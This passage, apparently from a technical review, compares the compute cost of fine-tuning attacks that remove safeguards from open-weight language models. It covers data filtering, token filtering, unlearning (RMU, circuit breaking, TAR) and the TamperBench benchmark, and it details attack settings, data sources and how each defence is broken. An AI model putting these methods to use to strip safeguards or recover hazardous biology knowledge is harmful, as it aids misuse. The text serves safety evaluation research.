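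The word list is deliberately crude. On a test set that included web pages, it caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The most compute-intensive version of the pipeline, which used the classifier in both phases, took 2.6 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 0.83 per cent of the compute for training the model.

Models can answer many WMDP-Bio questions correctly without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two subsets. One contains the 868 multiple-choice questions left after removing those 405. The other has 1,076 questions in cloze format, where the model never sees the options together. Instead, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns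 to each answer and takes the most likely one.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, 868 harder-to-guess questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze format | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers before any attack. The filtered models score at or near the 25 per cent expected from random guessing in cloze format, and about ten points above that on multiple-choice questions.

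Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, and is probably noise. TAR lowered its model's MMLU score by more than ten points. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. Because the filter is wrong about web pages more often than it is right, knowledge of legitimate biology seems most likely to suffer.

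### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

The attack trained on all 24,453 papers in WMDP's hazardous biology collection. Split into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens, the papers yield about 80,000 training examples. Two passes through these examples in batches of 16 take 10,000 steps and cover 305 million tokens. The learning rate was 2 × 10^-5. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack four times on each model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, and reported the average. Mixing in ordinary text from Wikipedia did not make the attack stronger.

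The collection includes papers that the benchmark's developers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, so the attacked models were trained twice on text containing at least some of the answers.

As baselines, O'Brien and colleagues applied two unlearning methods to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, which the previous section called Representation Rerouting, trains the model so that its internal activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. The second method adds latent adversarial training, in which the model learns to withstand deliberate disturbances of its activations. They left out TAR because training it takes a lot of compute and is delicate, and because Che and colleagues and Qi and colleagues had found that it could be broken and that it damaged the model.

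The filtered models resisted all 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that these models outperformed the unlearning baselines by more than a factor of ten. They plot accuracy against steps and set no score at which a model counts as broken, so "resisted" means that accuracy stayed low compared with the other models, though not necessarily at the level of guessing.

Deep Ignorance also reports the same attack with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly failed, with or without the adversarial training, while the filtered models' accuracy did not change. TAR failed a similar check when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own retain set. Harmless text can restore knowledge that a model is suppressing but can't supply knowledge it never had, so the filtered models' unchanged accuracy is good evidence that filtering kept the targeted knowledge out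 of them.

The filtered models were not the most resistant in one test, an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and adds an optimised disturbance to the activations. The attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not in cloze format. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models to guess better.

### What the attack cost

At 6 FLOPs per parameter and token, full fine-tuning takes

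6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPs.

At the speed assumed in the first section, that takes 8.6 hours on one H100 and costs about $24 at $2.74 an hour. LoRA lowers the cost to about $16. O'Brien and colleagues report that the attacks took 17 hours on two H200 processors, which are newer than the H100. At the H100's hourly price, each run cost about $23 if the 17 hours covered all four runs, close to the calculated $24, or $93 if each run took 17 hours.

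The attack uses 0.055 per cent as many tokens as the model's pretraining. Comparing FLOPs gives the same share only if both figures come from the same formula. O'Brien and colleagues measured their pretraining at 3.14 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 8.3 per parameter per token instead of the formula's 6, mainly because they recomputed some intermediate results to save memory. Dividing the attack's calculated FLOPs by the measured pretraining FLOPs gives 0.04 per cent, which understates the share by more than a quarter.

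The largest attack by TAR's own red team used less than two millionths of Llama 3's pretraining compute. As a share of pretraining compute, this attack is about 300 times larger. The attack itself accounts for a factor of about ten, and the model's smaller amount of pretraining for a factor of about 30. If O'Brien and colleagues had trained their model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did, the same attack would be 0.002 per cent of the total. Stating resistance as a share of pretraining compute therefore makes an undertrained model look more resistant.

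Pretraining one of these models took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about $43,000 at today's price. An attacker who stays below one per cent of that could still spend about $430, or 18 times the test's budget. Even the defender's filtering pipeline used about 20 times as much compute as the attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more.

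O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the harder thing to get. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker without such a collection might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. In their own test, the data was free because the collection already existed.

### The table of earlier attacks

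In an appendix table, O'Brien and colleagues compare their attack with those in ten earlier studies, all of which tried to extract hazardous biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. The table lists each study's maximum number of unique examples, batch size and number of steps. *Deep Ignorance* has the highest figures for unique examples, steps, and steps multiplied by batch size.

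The number of unique examples shows how much material there was to learn from, but not how many times the model trained on it. The number of steps doesn't account for batch size. Multiplying steps by batch size gives the number of examples processed, including repeats, which is the closest of these measures to compute. But it counts a one-line question the same as a 2,048-token extract from a paper, and an example processed by a 1-billion-parameter model the same as one processed by an 8-billion-parameter model. None of the columns records sequence length, model size, or whether the attacker used LoRA.

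Five of the studies show how much this matters. In one of them, a 2024 test of unlearning methods, Jakub Łucki and colleagues ran 3,000 steps with one example per batch.

| Study | Unique examples | Steps | Steps × batch size | Largest run in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 1,000 | 64,000 | 2.5 × 10^18 |
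| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 500 | 64,000 | about 1.3 × 10^18 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | at most 3 × 10^17 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 16 | 1,024 | about 10^16 |

The FLOPs for Qi, Tamirisa and Che come from the measurements and estimates in the previous section. The Łucki figure is based on an 8-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens per example, so it is probably too high.

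*Deep Ignorance* still ranks first when attacks are measured in FLOPs, and by a wider margin. It processed 2.5 times as many examples as Qi and colleagues did in their standard attack on TAR, but used about 14 times the compute because its examples were six or seven times as long. The order of the other studies depends on the measure. Łucki and colleagues rank second by steps and fourth by compute. Tamirisa and colleagues processed as many examples as Qi and colleagues but used about half the compute. Some of the six earlier studies omitted here are so close that their order could depend on the length of their texts. For example, two of them processed 5,880 and 6,280 examples.

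Each entry in the table is the maximum over all of a study's experiments, so the largest batch and the largest number of steps may come from different runs. Che and colleagues also ran some attacks for 25 or 50 steps, not 16. Neither point changes which study ranks first.

### The same model at 60 per cent after 126 steps

In February 2026, a very different figure appeared for one of the same models. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested a range of published defences at several learning rates and counted the steps until a model passed 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio. The strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model got there after 126 steps on average, give or take 20, at a learning rate of 3 × 10^-5.

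The safeguard held for 10,000 steps in one laboratory's test and failed after 126 in another's. The two tests differ in almost everything, unlike the tests of TAR, where seeds and schedules decided the outcome.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 24,453 biology papers | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions |
| Test questions | Harder-to-guess multiple choice; cloze format | 255 other WMDP-Bio questions, not screened for guessing |
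| Criterion | None fixed; comparison between models | Accuracy above 60 per cent |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10^-5 | 10^-5 and 3 × 10^-5 |
| Batch size | 16 | 6 |
| Longest run | 10,000 steps | 510 steps |

The training data is the largest difference. Rosati and colleagues split the benchmark, fine-tuned on four fifths of the questions and tested on the rest. The training questions therefore had the same writers, six topics and format as the test questions. At six questions per batch, 126 steps cover 756 questions, so the model passed the target before it had trained on every question in the training set once.

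The 60 per cent target is higher than the unfiltered model's score of 52.8 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, so an attacked model that reaches it has done more than recover what the filter removed. It must have learned something from the questions that 550 billion tokens of unfiltered training did not teach, whether biology or the habits of the people who wrote the test.

Another experiment suggests that WMDP-Bio scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false biology and added the result to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models even more ignorant. Accuracy often rose instead, and they suspect this was because text that resembled biology had made the models better at exploiting cues in the answers.

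Guessing from the options probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. The 405 questions that three models could answer from the options alone make up 32 per cent of the benchmark. If the attacked model got all of them right and stayed at 35 per cent on the others, it would score about 55 per cent overall. To reach the 61.8 per cent that Rosati and colleagues measured, it would need about 44 per cent on the others, roughly the unfiltered model's level. Some of those remaining questions may contain weaker cues that a model can learn from a thousand examples. General practice with multiple-choice tests does not seem to be enough, since O'Brien and colleagues trained a weakly filtered model on nearly 100,000 unrelated multiple-choice questions and its accuracy rose by only 2 points.

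The learning rate also mattered. At 10^-5, Rosati and colleagues trained on the same questions for the full 510 steps and reached only 47.6 per cent. Training at three times that rate succeeded in a quarter of the steps. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between the two, and it is unknown whether theirs is high enough to succeed quickly on this data.

The two results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues measured how much a filtered model learns from training on biology papers, while Rosati and colleagues measured how quickly it learns to pass a particular exam from practice questions. O'Brien and colleagues also expected other attacks to extract more from their models. In *Deep Ignorance*, one kind of attack used 10,000 steps, or 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPs, without success. The 126-step result shows that this is not the minimum an attacker would need, although the paper is commonly read that way.

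Two measurements would answer most of the remaining questions. One is the attacked model's score in cloze format, where it can't use cues from comparing the options. The other is the number of steps the same attack takes on the unfiltered sister model, which would show how many of the 126 steps are due to the filter. Rosati and colleagues report neither in their comparison.

### What the attacker trains on

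The two attacks differ far more in compute than their step counts, 126 and 10,000, suggest. If a WMDP question takes about 200 tokens, 756 of them come to 150,000 tokens and 6.3 × 10^15 FLOPs, which is one two-thousandth of the longer attack's compute and costs about a cent. Part of this gap is due to the learning rate, the choice of test questions and the target. But 300 million tokens of papers, including sources of the test questions, achieved less than a few hundred short questions did, and the difference in data is the most obvious reason. A paper mentions the relevant fact once among thousands of other words, so most of the compute goes into learning to predict those words, while a short question contains little besides the fact.

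A compute budget is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the data. An evaluator who chooses inefficient data will find that even a weak safeguard takes a lot of compute to break. An attacker can also spend less on compute and more on data, which a FLOP count leaves out. The compute for training on the practice questions costs a cent, but experts had to write the questions, which belong to datasets that cost WMDP's developers over $200,000.

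Neither budget applies directly to a real attacker. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon isn't trying to pass a benchmark, and has no practice questions as close to the task as one part of WMDP is to another. They may have to train on something like the papers, which would make O'Brien and colleagues' result more relevant. But that result is a more limited guarantee because it covers only one dataset and learning rate.

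The effect of filtering also depends on the kind of behaviour the developer filters out. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two small chat models from another team, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. They argue that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for a general willingness to comply, which needs no particular facts. Casper and colleagues note that even for knowledge, filtering has not given durable protection on some narrower scientific topics.

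### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the hazardous collection, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a biology text.

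Circuit breaking worked better here because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text from any source. Models with both defences resisted the abstracts and kept the resistance to fine-tuning that filtering provides. When O'Brien and colleagues combined the two attacks, fine-tuning a model and then giving it the abstract, none of the defences worked.

An attacker who has the right documents can put a passage in the prompt, which takes no training compute, so the compute needed to tamper with a filtered model is a poor measure of how hard it is for that attacker to get a harmful answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such an attacker could read the documents, which limits how much the model adds. This is persuasive when a single abstract contains the answer, but less so when a novice has a pile of specialist papers and needs them explained.

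## Token-level filtering: attack cost as a share of pretraining compute

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens out of the training data. They measured how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach a fixed target and compared that amount with the compute used for pretraining, for models of six sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered whole documents, instead fixed the attacker's budget and measured how far accuracy rose.

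Models this small show little dangerous knowledge even without a filter, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted to minimize the models' medical knowledge without reducing their knowledge of biology. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical biochemistry.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

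Only about 23 per cent of documents in the training data, a collection of educational web pages, contain no medical tokens. A document filter therefore has to keep a good deal of medical text or remove a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford's filter flagged 18 per cent of the documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

The token filter uses a small language model that reads the context on both sides of each token and estimates whether the token is medical. The paper tests two ways of handling flagged tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads them as context but doesn't learn to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in sentences.

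At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored close to random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and matched the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score.

### The cost of catching up

The attacker in this test fine-tunes the model on medical research articles from PubMed. The attack succeeds when the model's loss on medical text, its average error in predicting the next token, is as low as that of an unfiltered model. For each model, Rathi and Radford tried a range of learning rates and kept the one that reached this point in the fewest steps. The result counts only the compute for that run, as if the attacker already knew the best learning rate. At two of the six model sizes, the best learning rate was the highest one tried, so a higher one might have reduced the compute further.

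For comparison, Rathi and Radford also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method published in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark. RMU fine-tunes a trained model. On text from the domain to be forgotten, it pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a random direction, so later layers receive something close to noise. On other text, it keeps the activations close to those of the original model. Rathi and Radford let RMU change only three layers, which leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including any medical knowledge stored there.

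| Safeguard at 1.8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

For a given model size, the ratio of tokens equals the ratio of FLOPs. The paper's introduction rounds the 13 to ten. An attacker needs nearly nine times as much compute to undo token removal as to undo document filtering, which is only modestly better than unlearning. The likely reason is the medical content in documents that the document filter lets through.

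RMU had the highest loss before the attack, about three times that of token removal, but its loss fell steeply within a few steps. Performance before an attack is a poor guide to how much compute the attack will take.

For every safeguard, attacking a larger model took less fine-tuning as a share of its pretraining compute. The share fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

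### The 7,000-fold slowdown

The abstract of the same paper gives a far larger number. For the largest models, token filtering causes a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine. This is easy to mistake for the price of an attack, but it compares two pretraining runs and involves no attacker. Suppose a filtered model, trained with compute C_f, ends with a certain loss on medical text. If an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with compute C_b, the slowdown is

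C_f / C_b.

Rathi and Radford find C_b by plotting the unfiltered models' loss against their compute, both on logarithmic scales, and drawing straight lines between the points. In an invented example, unfiltered models reach a loss of 4.0 with 10^18 FLOPs and 2.0 with 10^20, while a filtered model trained with 10^20 FLOPs reaches 2.83. On a logarithmic scale, 2.83 is halfway between 4.0 and 2.0, so C_b is halfway between 10^18 and 10^20, which is 10^19. The slowdown is 10^20 / 10^19, or a factor of ten.

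Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest difference in loss means a large slowdown. In the example, a loss 41 per cent above the unfiltered model's means a tenfold slowdown, and a loss 3.8 times the unfiltered model's would mean a 7,000-fold slowdown.

The real figure may also involve some extrapolation. Rathi and Radford trained their models compute-optimally, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest took roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOPs. One seven-thousandth of that is 5.7 × 10^16 FLOPs, about an eighth of the compute for the 61-million-parameter model. Unless they also trained a smaller unfiltered model, they had to extend the curve below the smallest model they describe. The 7,000 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

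An attacker doesn't face this slowdown, because the attacker supplies the medical text that the filter removed. Token removal is over 200 times as effective as document filtering when measured by slowdown, where document filtering's factor is about 30, but nine times as effective when measured by the compute an attack needs. As models grow, the slowdown rises while the attack's share of pretraining compute falls.

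### What a share gains and hides

Pretraining the largest of these models took almost 900 times as much compute as pretraining the smallest, so an attack can take more compute on a larger model yet equal a smaller share of that model's pretraining compute.

Doubling the parameters of a compute-optimal model also doubles its training tokens, so pretraining takes four times the compute. If the attacker's share of pretraining compute stays constant, the attack also takes four times the compute. If the share halves, the attacker needs the same number of tokens as before but twice the compute, because each token takes twice as much. The larger model takes less compute to attack only if its share is less than a quarter of the smaller model's. Rathi and Radford find that larger models need proportionally less compute to attack, but they plot the shares as falling curves and give numbers only for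 the ratios between safeguards, so we can't tell from this finding whether a larger model takes less compute to attack overall.

At the speed and price assumed in the first section, pretraining the experiment's 1.8-billion-parameter model costs about $750, and one per cent of that is $7.50. One per cent of Llama 3 8B's pretraining compute would cost about $13,700. But nobody has shown that a share measured on the small model also applies to Llama 3 8B, which was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for the small model.

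Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could efficiently train the filtered knowledge back in for trusted users, while an adversary would still find this quite expensive. Both need roughly the same compute, so the difference is in their budgets, and this difference offers protection only if the pretraining run was large.

### Identical outputs, different relearning costs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why undoing unlearning takes so much less compute than undoing filtering. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and then tried to remove the Korean. They also tried to remove multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter model while keeping addition and subtraction.

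They first trained an "oracle" model on data without Korean, then trained the bilingual model to imitate its outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. All three had behaved alike before the attack, but the bilingual model's weights still contained its knowledge of Korean, which training on outputs had only hidden.

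This suggests a defence: apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model from random weights to imitate the result, a process called distillation. That costs about as much as pretraining. In a cheaper variant, Lee and colleagues mix the unlearned model's weights with random noise and repair the damage by distillation. They score the resistance as

(P_repaired − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

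where P is performance on the forgotten task after an attack. A score of 0 means no improvement on unlearning alone, and 1 means as much resistance as perfect data filtering. More noise gave a higher score but took more compute to repair. The strongest setting matched filtering with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

Lee and colleagues fixed the attacker's budget at 500 steps. They ran each attack at ten learning rates and reported the best result at every step, which comes closer to the worst case H(c) than a single run does. They describe their attacker as significantly stronger than those in contemporary work on unlearning, which is true when attacks are measured as a share of pretraining compute. The Korean attack uses 0.4 per cent of the pretraining compute, over 2,000 times the share of the largest attack by TAR's red team. In FLOPs, however, it is less than a two-hundredth the size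 of that attack, and it costs about a cent.

### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the compute needed to recover removed knowledge, as Rathi and Radford did. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with selective gradient masking, which sets aside a small part of each layer, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Articles labelled as biology update only those parts, and the developer sets them to zero after training. Biology content that the labels miss tends to end up in the same parts, so the method tolerates labelling errors better than a filter does.

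The study compared token-level filtering with RMU and two document filters, a weak one that removes biology articles and a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. The attack fine-tunes a model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matches that of an unfiltered model. The table lists these results alongside the fixed budgets used by Lee and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues. Token counts include the non-biology half of each batch, and FLOPs follow the 6N formula.

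| Attack | Type of measurement | Tokens | FLOPs | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov, RMU | Cost to recover | 26 million | 4.0 × 10^16 | 0.5% |
| Shilov, weak filter | Cost to recover | 170 million | 2.6 × 10^17 | 3.4% |
| Shilov, strict filter or gradient masking | Cost to recover | 184 million | 2.8 × 10^17 | 3.6% |
| Lee, Korean | Fixed budget | 8 million | 4.9 × 10^15 | 0.4% |
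| Lee, arithmetic | Fixed budget | 2 million | 3.5 × 10^15 | 2% |
| O'Brien, biology papers | Fixed budget | 300 million | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.055% |

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues uses by far the most compute, but that compute is the smallest share of what the model's pretraining used. The share is largest for the most expensive attack by Shilov and colleagues, which costs about 50 cents.

The shares are high partly because biology makes up 3.7 per cent of Wikipedia's text. The attacker had to train on about half as much biology as the unfiltered model had seen in pretraining. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that truly dangerous material is probably much rarer. If the compute needed to relearn material depends on how much of it there was to learn, relearning dangerous material would take a much smaller share of pretraining compute.

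The paper also reports the slowdown in pretraining, which again does not match the attack cost. An unfiltered model would reach the same biology loss with 5 or 4 per cent of the compute for the two filters, and with 1 per cent for gradient masking, so the slowdowns are 20, 25 and 100 times. Yet relearning took 325 steps with the weak filter and 350 with either of the others. Gradient masking therefore slows pretraining four or five times as much as the filters do, but relearning takes at most 25 more steps.

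Gradient masking slightly harms general ability, so its resistance to fine-tuning might have come from damage to the model, as critics said of TAR. To check this, Shilov and colleagues attacked filtered models that they had stopped training early, at about the same loss on general text. The model with gradient masking took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, so damage doesn't explain its resistance.

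Here, even with the weak document filter, the attack took 6.5 times as much compute as it did against RMU. This is hard to reconcile with Rathi and Radford, who found a factor of only 1.5 at 1.8 billion parameters and report that filtering's advantage grows with model size. The two teams used different domains, filters and attack data, and ran RMU for 250 and 1,000 steps respectively. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The claim that filtering is "several times more robust than unlearning" therefore depends on the version of RMU as much as on the filtering.

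### Loss as the target

Loss can be measured on models too small to answer exam questions, which is why all three teams use it in at least some of their experiments. But an attacked model could match the unfiltered model's loss while still knowing less medicine, and the test would then understate the compute needed to recover that knowledge. Rathi and Radford's unfiltered model learned from web pages, while the attacked model is trained on PubMed articles and tested on similar text, so some of its improvement probably comes from learning how medical papers are written. The test also has no utility constraint, so it doesn't show whether the attacked model is still good at anything else.

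Rathi and Radford also warn that the benefits of filtering could shrink again in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples that a filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Lee and colleagues also tested their method on a finished model from Google, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and scored it on WMDP questions instead of loss. Distillation made unlearning harder to reverse, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by about five points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They could repair the model with only 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent of what Google had used for pretraining, so they had to add much less noise. When they added as much noise as in the main comparisons on the small models, MMLU accuracy stayed at 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. Recovering from that much noise had taken 20 to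 35 per cent of the small models' pretraining data, which for Gemma 2 would be 400 to 700 billion tokens.

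## TamperBench: should failed attempts count towards the budget?

Rathi and Radford counted only the compute of the best run against each model and left out the compute used to find it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, made hyperparameter search a standard part of the test. Their benchmark tests 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. For eight of the nine, the attacker gets 40 trials against each model.

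### One attack, 40 trials

Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two use harmless text, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. Three train directly on harmful requests and answers, one with full fine-tuning, one with LoRA and one with the data translated into French. The other three are versions of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests with a particular wording or framing so that it learns to comply with requests of that form. The ninth attack leaves the weights unchanged and optimises an artificial addition to the model's internal representation of the prompt.

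Every fine-tuning run uses 1,350 examples in batches of 16. Optuna, an automated search program, chooses the learning rate and its schedule, the prompt format, the number of steps (one of six values from 16 to 1,024) and, for LoRA, the rank. It bases later choices on the results of earlier trials. After each trial, the evaluator measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general capability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

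At the end, Hossain and colleagues discard every trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent relative to the untampered model. For example, they keep a trial in which accuracy fell from 40 per cent to 36. They then take the highest StrongREJECT score among the remaining trials as the result for that model and attack.

A fixed set of examples doesn't fix the amount of training. A run of 16 steps processes 256 examples, while a run of 1,024 steps processes 16,384, or about 12 passes through the data. (The published settings also list a single pass, which would end after 85 steps. In the Hugging Face software that TamperBench uses, a step limit normally overrides the number of passes.)

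TamperBench uses Optuna to maximize only harmfulness, then filters the results by the utility constraint. The search may therefore use many of its 40 trials on settings that ruin the model. An attacker who included capability in the search could probably find better settings in the same number of trials.

### Harmful answers from a ruined model

When Hossain and colleagues dropped the constraint and picked the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score regardless of capability, full fine-tuning on harmful data lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy by about 41 percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, a defended Llama model's accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero. Such models score as very harmful on StrongREJECT because they comply and sound specific, but they would give little real help to someone who wanted it. Even relaxing the limit from 10 to 20 per cent raised the harmfulness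 scores, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

MMLU-Pro accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for some other abilities. Hossain and colleagues compared several benchmarks on 48 combinations of model and attack. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10 per cent in 28 of them. In 79 to 89 per cent of those 28 cases, depending on the test, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least 10 per cent. LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research, showed no such relationship, so the constraint is least informative about a subject where misuse could do great damage.

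The 10 per cent limit is also close to the measurement error. At 40 per cent accuracy on 560 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, and the limit allows accuracy to fall by 4 points. Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error, but taking the best of 40 trials favours those that stayed within the limit by luck. The earlier version used 140 questions, so its standard error was 4 points, as large as the permitted fall.

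A more serious problem is that the limit is relative to each model's starting score. The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scores only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, while the other defended models score at least 40. An attacker can therefore pass the test on TAR with a score of about 16 per cent, not far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten options. TAR's score is low partly because some of its answers omit the required letter, but a more lenient grader still gave it only 24 per cent. The limit makes the attacker preserve the capability that remains after the defence, so the evaluator has to report separately how much the defence destroyed.

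### What the search found

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while meeting the utility constraint. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most harmful attack. Further training by the developer had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. The Qwen3 models with this training were somewhat harder to make harmful than their base models, while the reverse was true for Llama 3.

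The 21 include five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights released by the defences' own developers. Besides TAR and circuit breaking, these are:

- CRL, which extends circuit breaking by teaching the model to group its activations on harmful prompts together
- LAT, the latent adversarial training described in the section on *Deep Ignorance*
- ReFAT, which simulates the removal of the model's internal refusal signal during training.

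All five exceeded 0.74 in their worst case, but their averages differ widely. Hossain and colleagues averaged the best score from each malicious attack, using a judge that runs locally instead of the GPT-4o-mini judge behind the main results. The average was 0.41 for TAR, 0.70 for CRL and 0.76 for the undefended model. So most of the attacks did badly against TAR, even after 40 trials each, though at least one did well.

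Hossain and colleagues suggest that this average reflects how much searching an attacker might need. It does reflect the search among kinds of attack, because an attacker who picks one at random is more likely to fail against TAR. But it reflects little of the search for good settings, since each score in the average is already the best of up to 40 trials.

TAR's worst score also depended on the data and number of steps the attacker was allowed. In the earlier version of the paper, direct harmful fine-tuning used 64 examples and the search stopped at 512 steps. TAR's worst score was then about 0.67, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR's worst score exceeded 0.74 after Hossain and colleagues increased both limits and raised the share of harmful data in jailbreak-tuning from 2 per cent to 100 per cent. Both versions gave the attacker 40 trials.

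TamperBench also searched over the settings of two defences, running 30 trials for each to find the version with the lowest harmfulness after an attack. One was Booster, which trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning achieves as little as possible. The other was a simplified TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64. The paper still concludes overall that defences of this kind, which are built into the model before release, are largely unsuccessful under systematic testing.

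In that search, the defender tuned against a single weakened attack, fixed at the settings that had worked best on the undefended model. A real attacker can search again once the defence is finished. A defence can also easily achieve a low score after an attack by damaging the model. Two other defences that Hossain and colleagues re-implemented, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 40 per cent to about 8, although ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data caused a similar drop.

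Testing a defense with a single untuned attack can be misleading, as the results for Booster show. To check their implementation, Hossain and colleagues ran one LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B, and Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.18 to 0.03. The attack hardly worked even on the undefended model, where it reached only 0.18, so the sixfold reduction is weak evidence that Booster works.

### The price of 40 trials

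TamperBench doesn't state its budget in FLOPs, but we can estimate it. If Optuna chose each of the six step counts equally often, an average run would have 333 steps. Assuming 200 tokens per example (the limit is 2,048), it would process 1.07 million tokens. Fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 5.1 × 10^16 FLOPs and costs about 10 cents at the speed and price assumed in the first section. Forty such runs take 2.0 × 10^18 FLOPs and cost $3.90.

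Counting only the winning run gives a much smaller budget, though not always one fortieth of the total. If the winning run has 1,024 steps, it costs 30 cents and the whole search costs 13 times as much. With 16 steps, it costs half a cent and the search costs over 800 times as much. Counting failed attempts can therefore change a reported budget by more than switching between most of the safeguards compared so far.

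Hossain and colleagues' remarks on running time suggest a higher total. They left the ninth attack out of the search because it needs so much compute. The paper's earlier version says that this attack takes about 3 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia processor, and that a 40-trial search takes about as long. The latest version says the attack needs 7 to 8 times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. If "a fine-tuning attack" means a single run, and the ninth attack still takes 3 hours, one fine-tuning run takes about 24 minutes and 40 runs take 16 hours. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the search would cost around $14. Longer examples, inefficient hardware use and the time spent testing each model could all explain the difference from $3.90.

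By the same reasoning, a trial in the latest version takes about five times as much computing time as one in the earlier version. Readers who see only "40 trials" would not notice the increase.

An evaluator can avoid using some of this compute by testing the model at intervals during one long run. A run of 1,024 steps passes through steps 16 and 512, so it can also provide the results for runs of those lengths. These results are exact if the learning rate is constant and approximate if its schedule depends on the length of the run. *TamperTest*, another framework for tamper resistance, measures safety and capability throughout fine-tuning and combines them into a single score, the tamper resistance integral.

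### The expected best result

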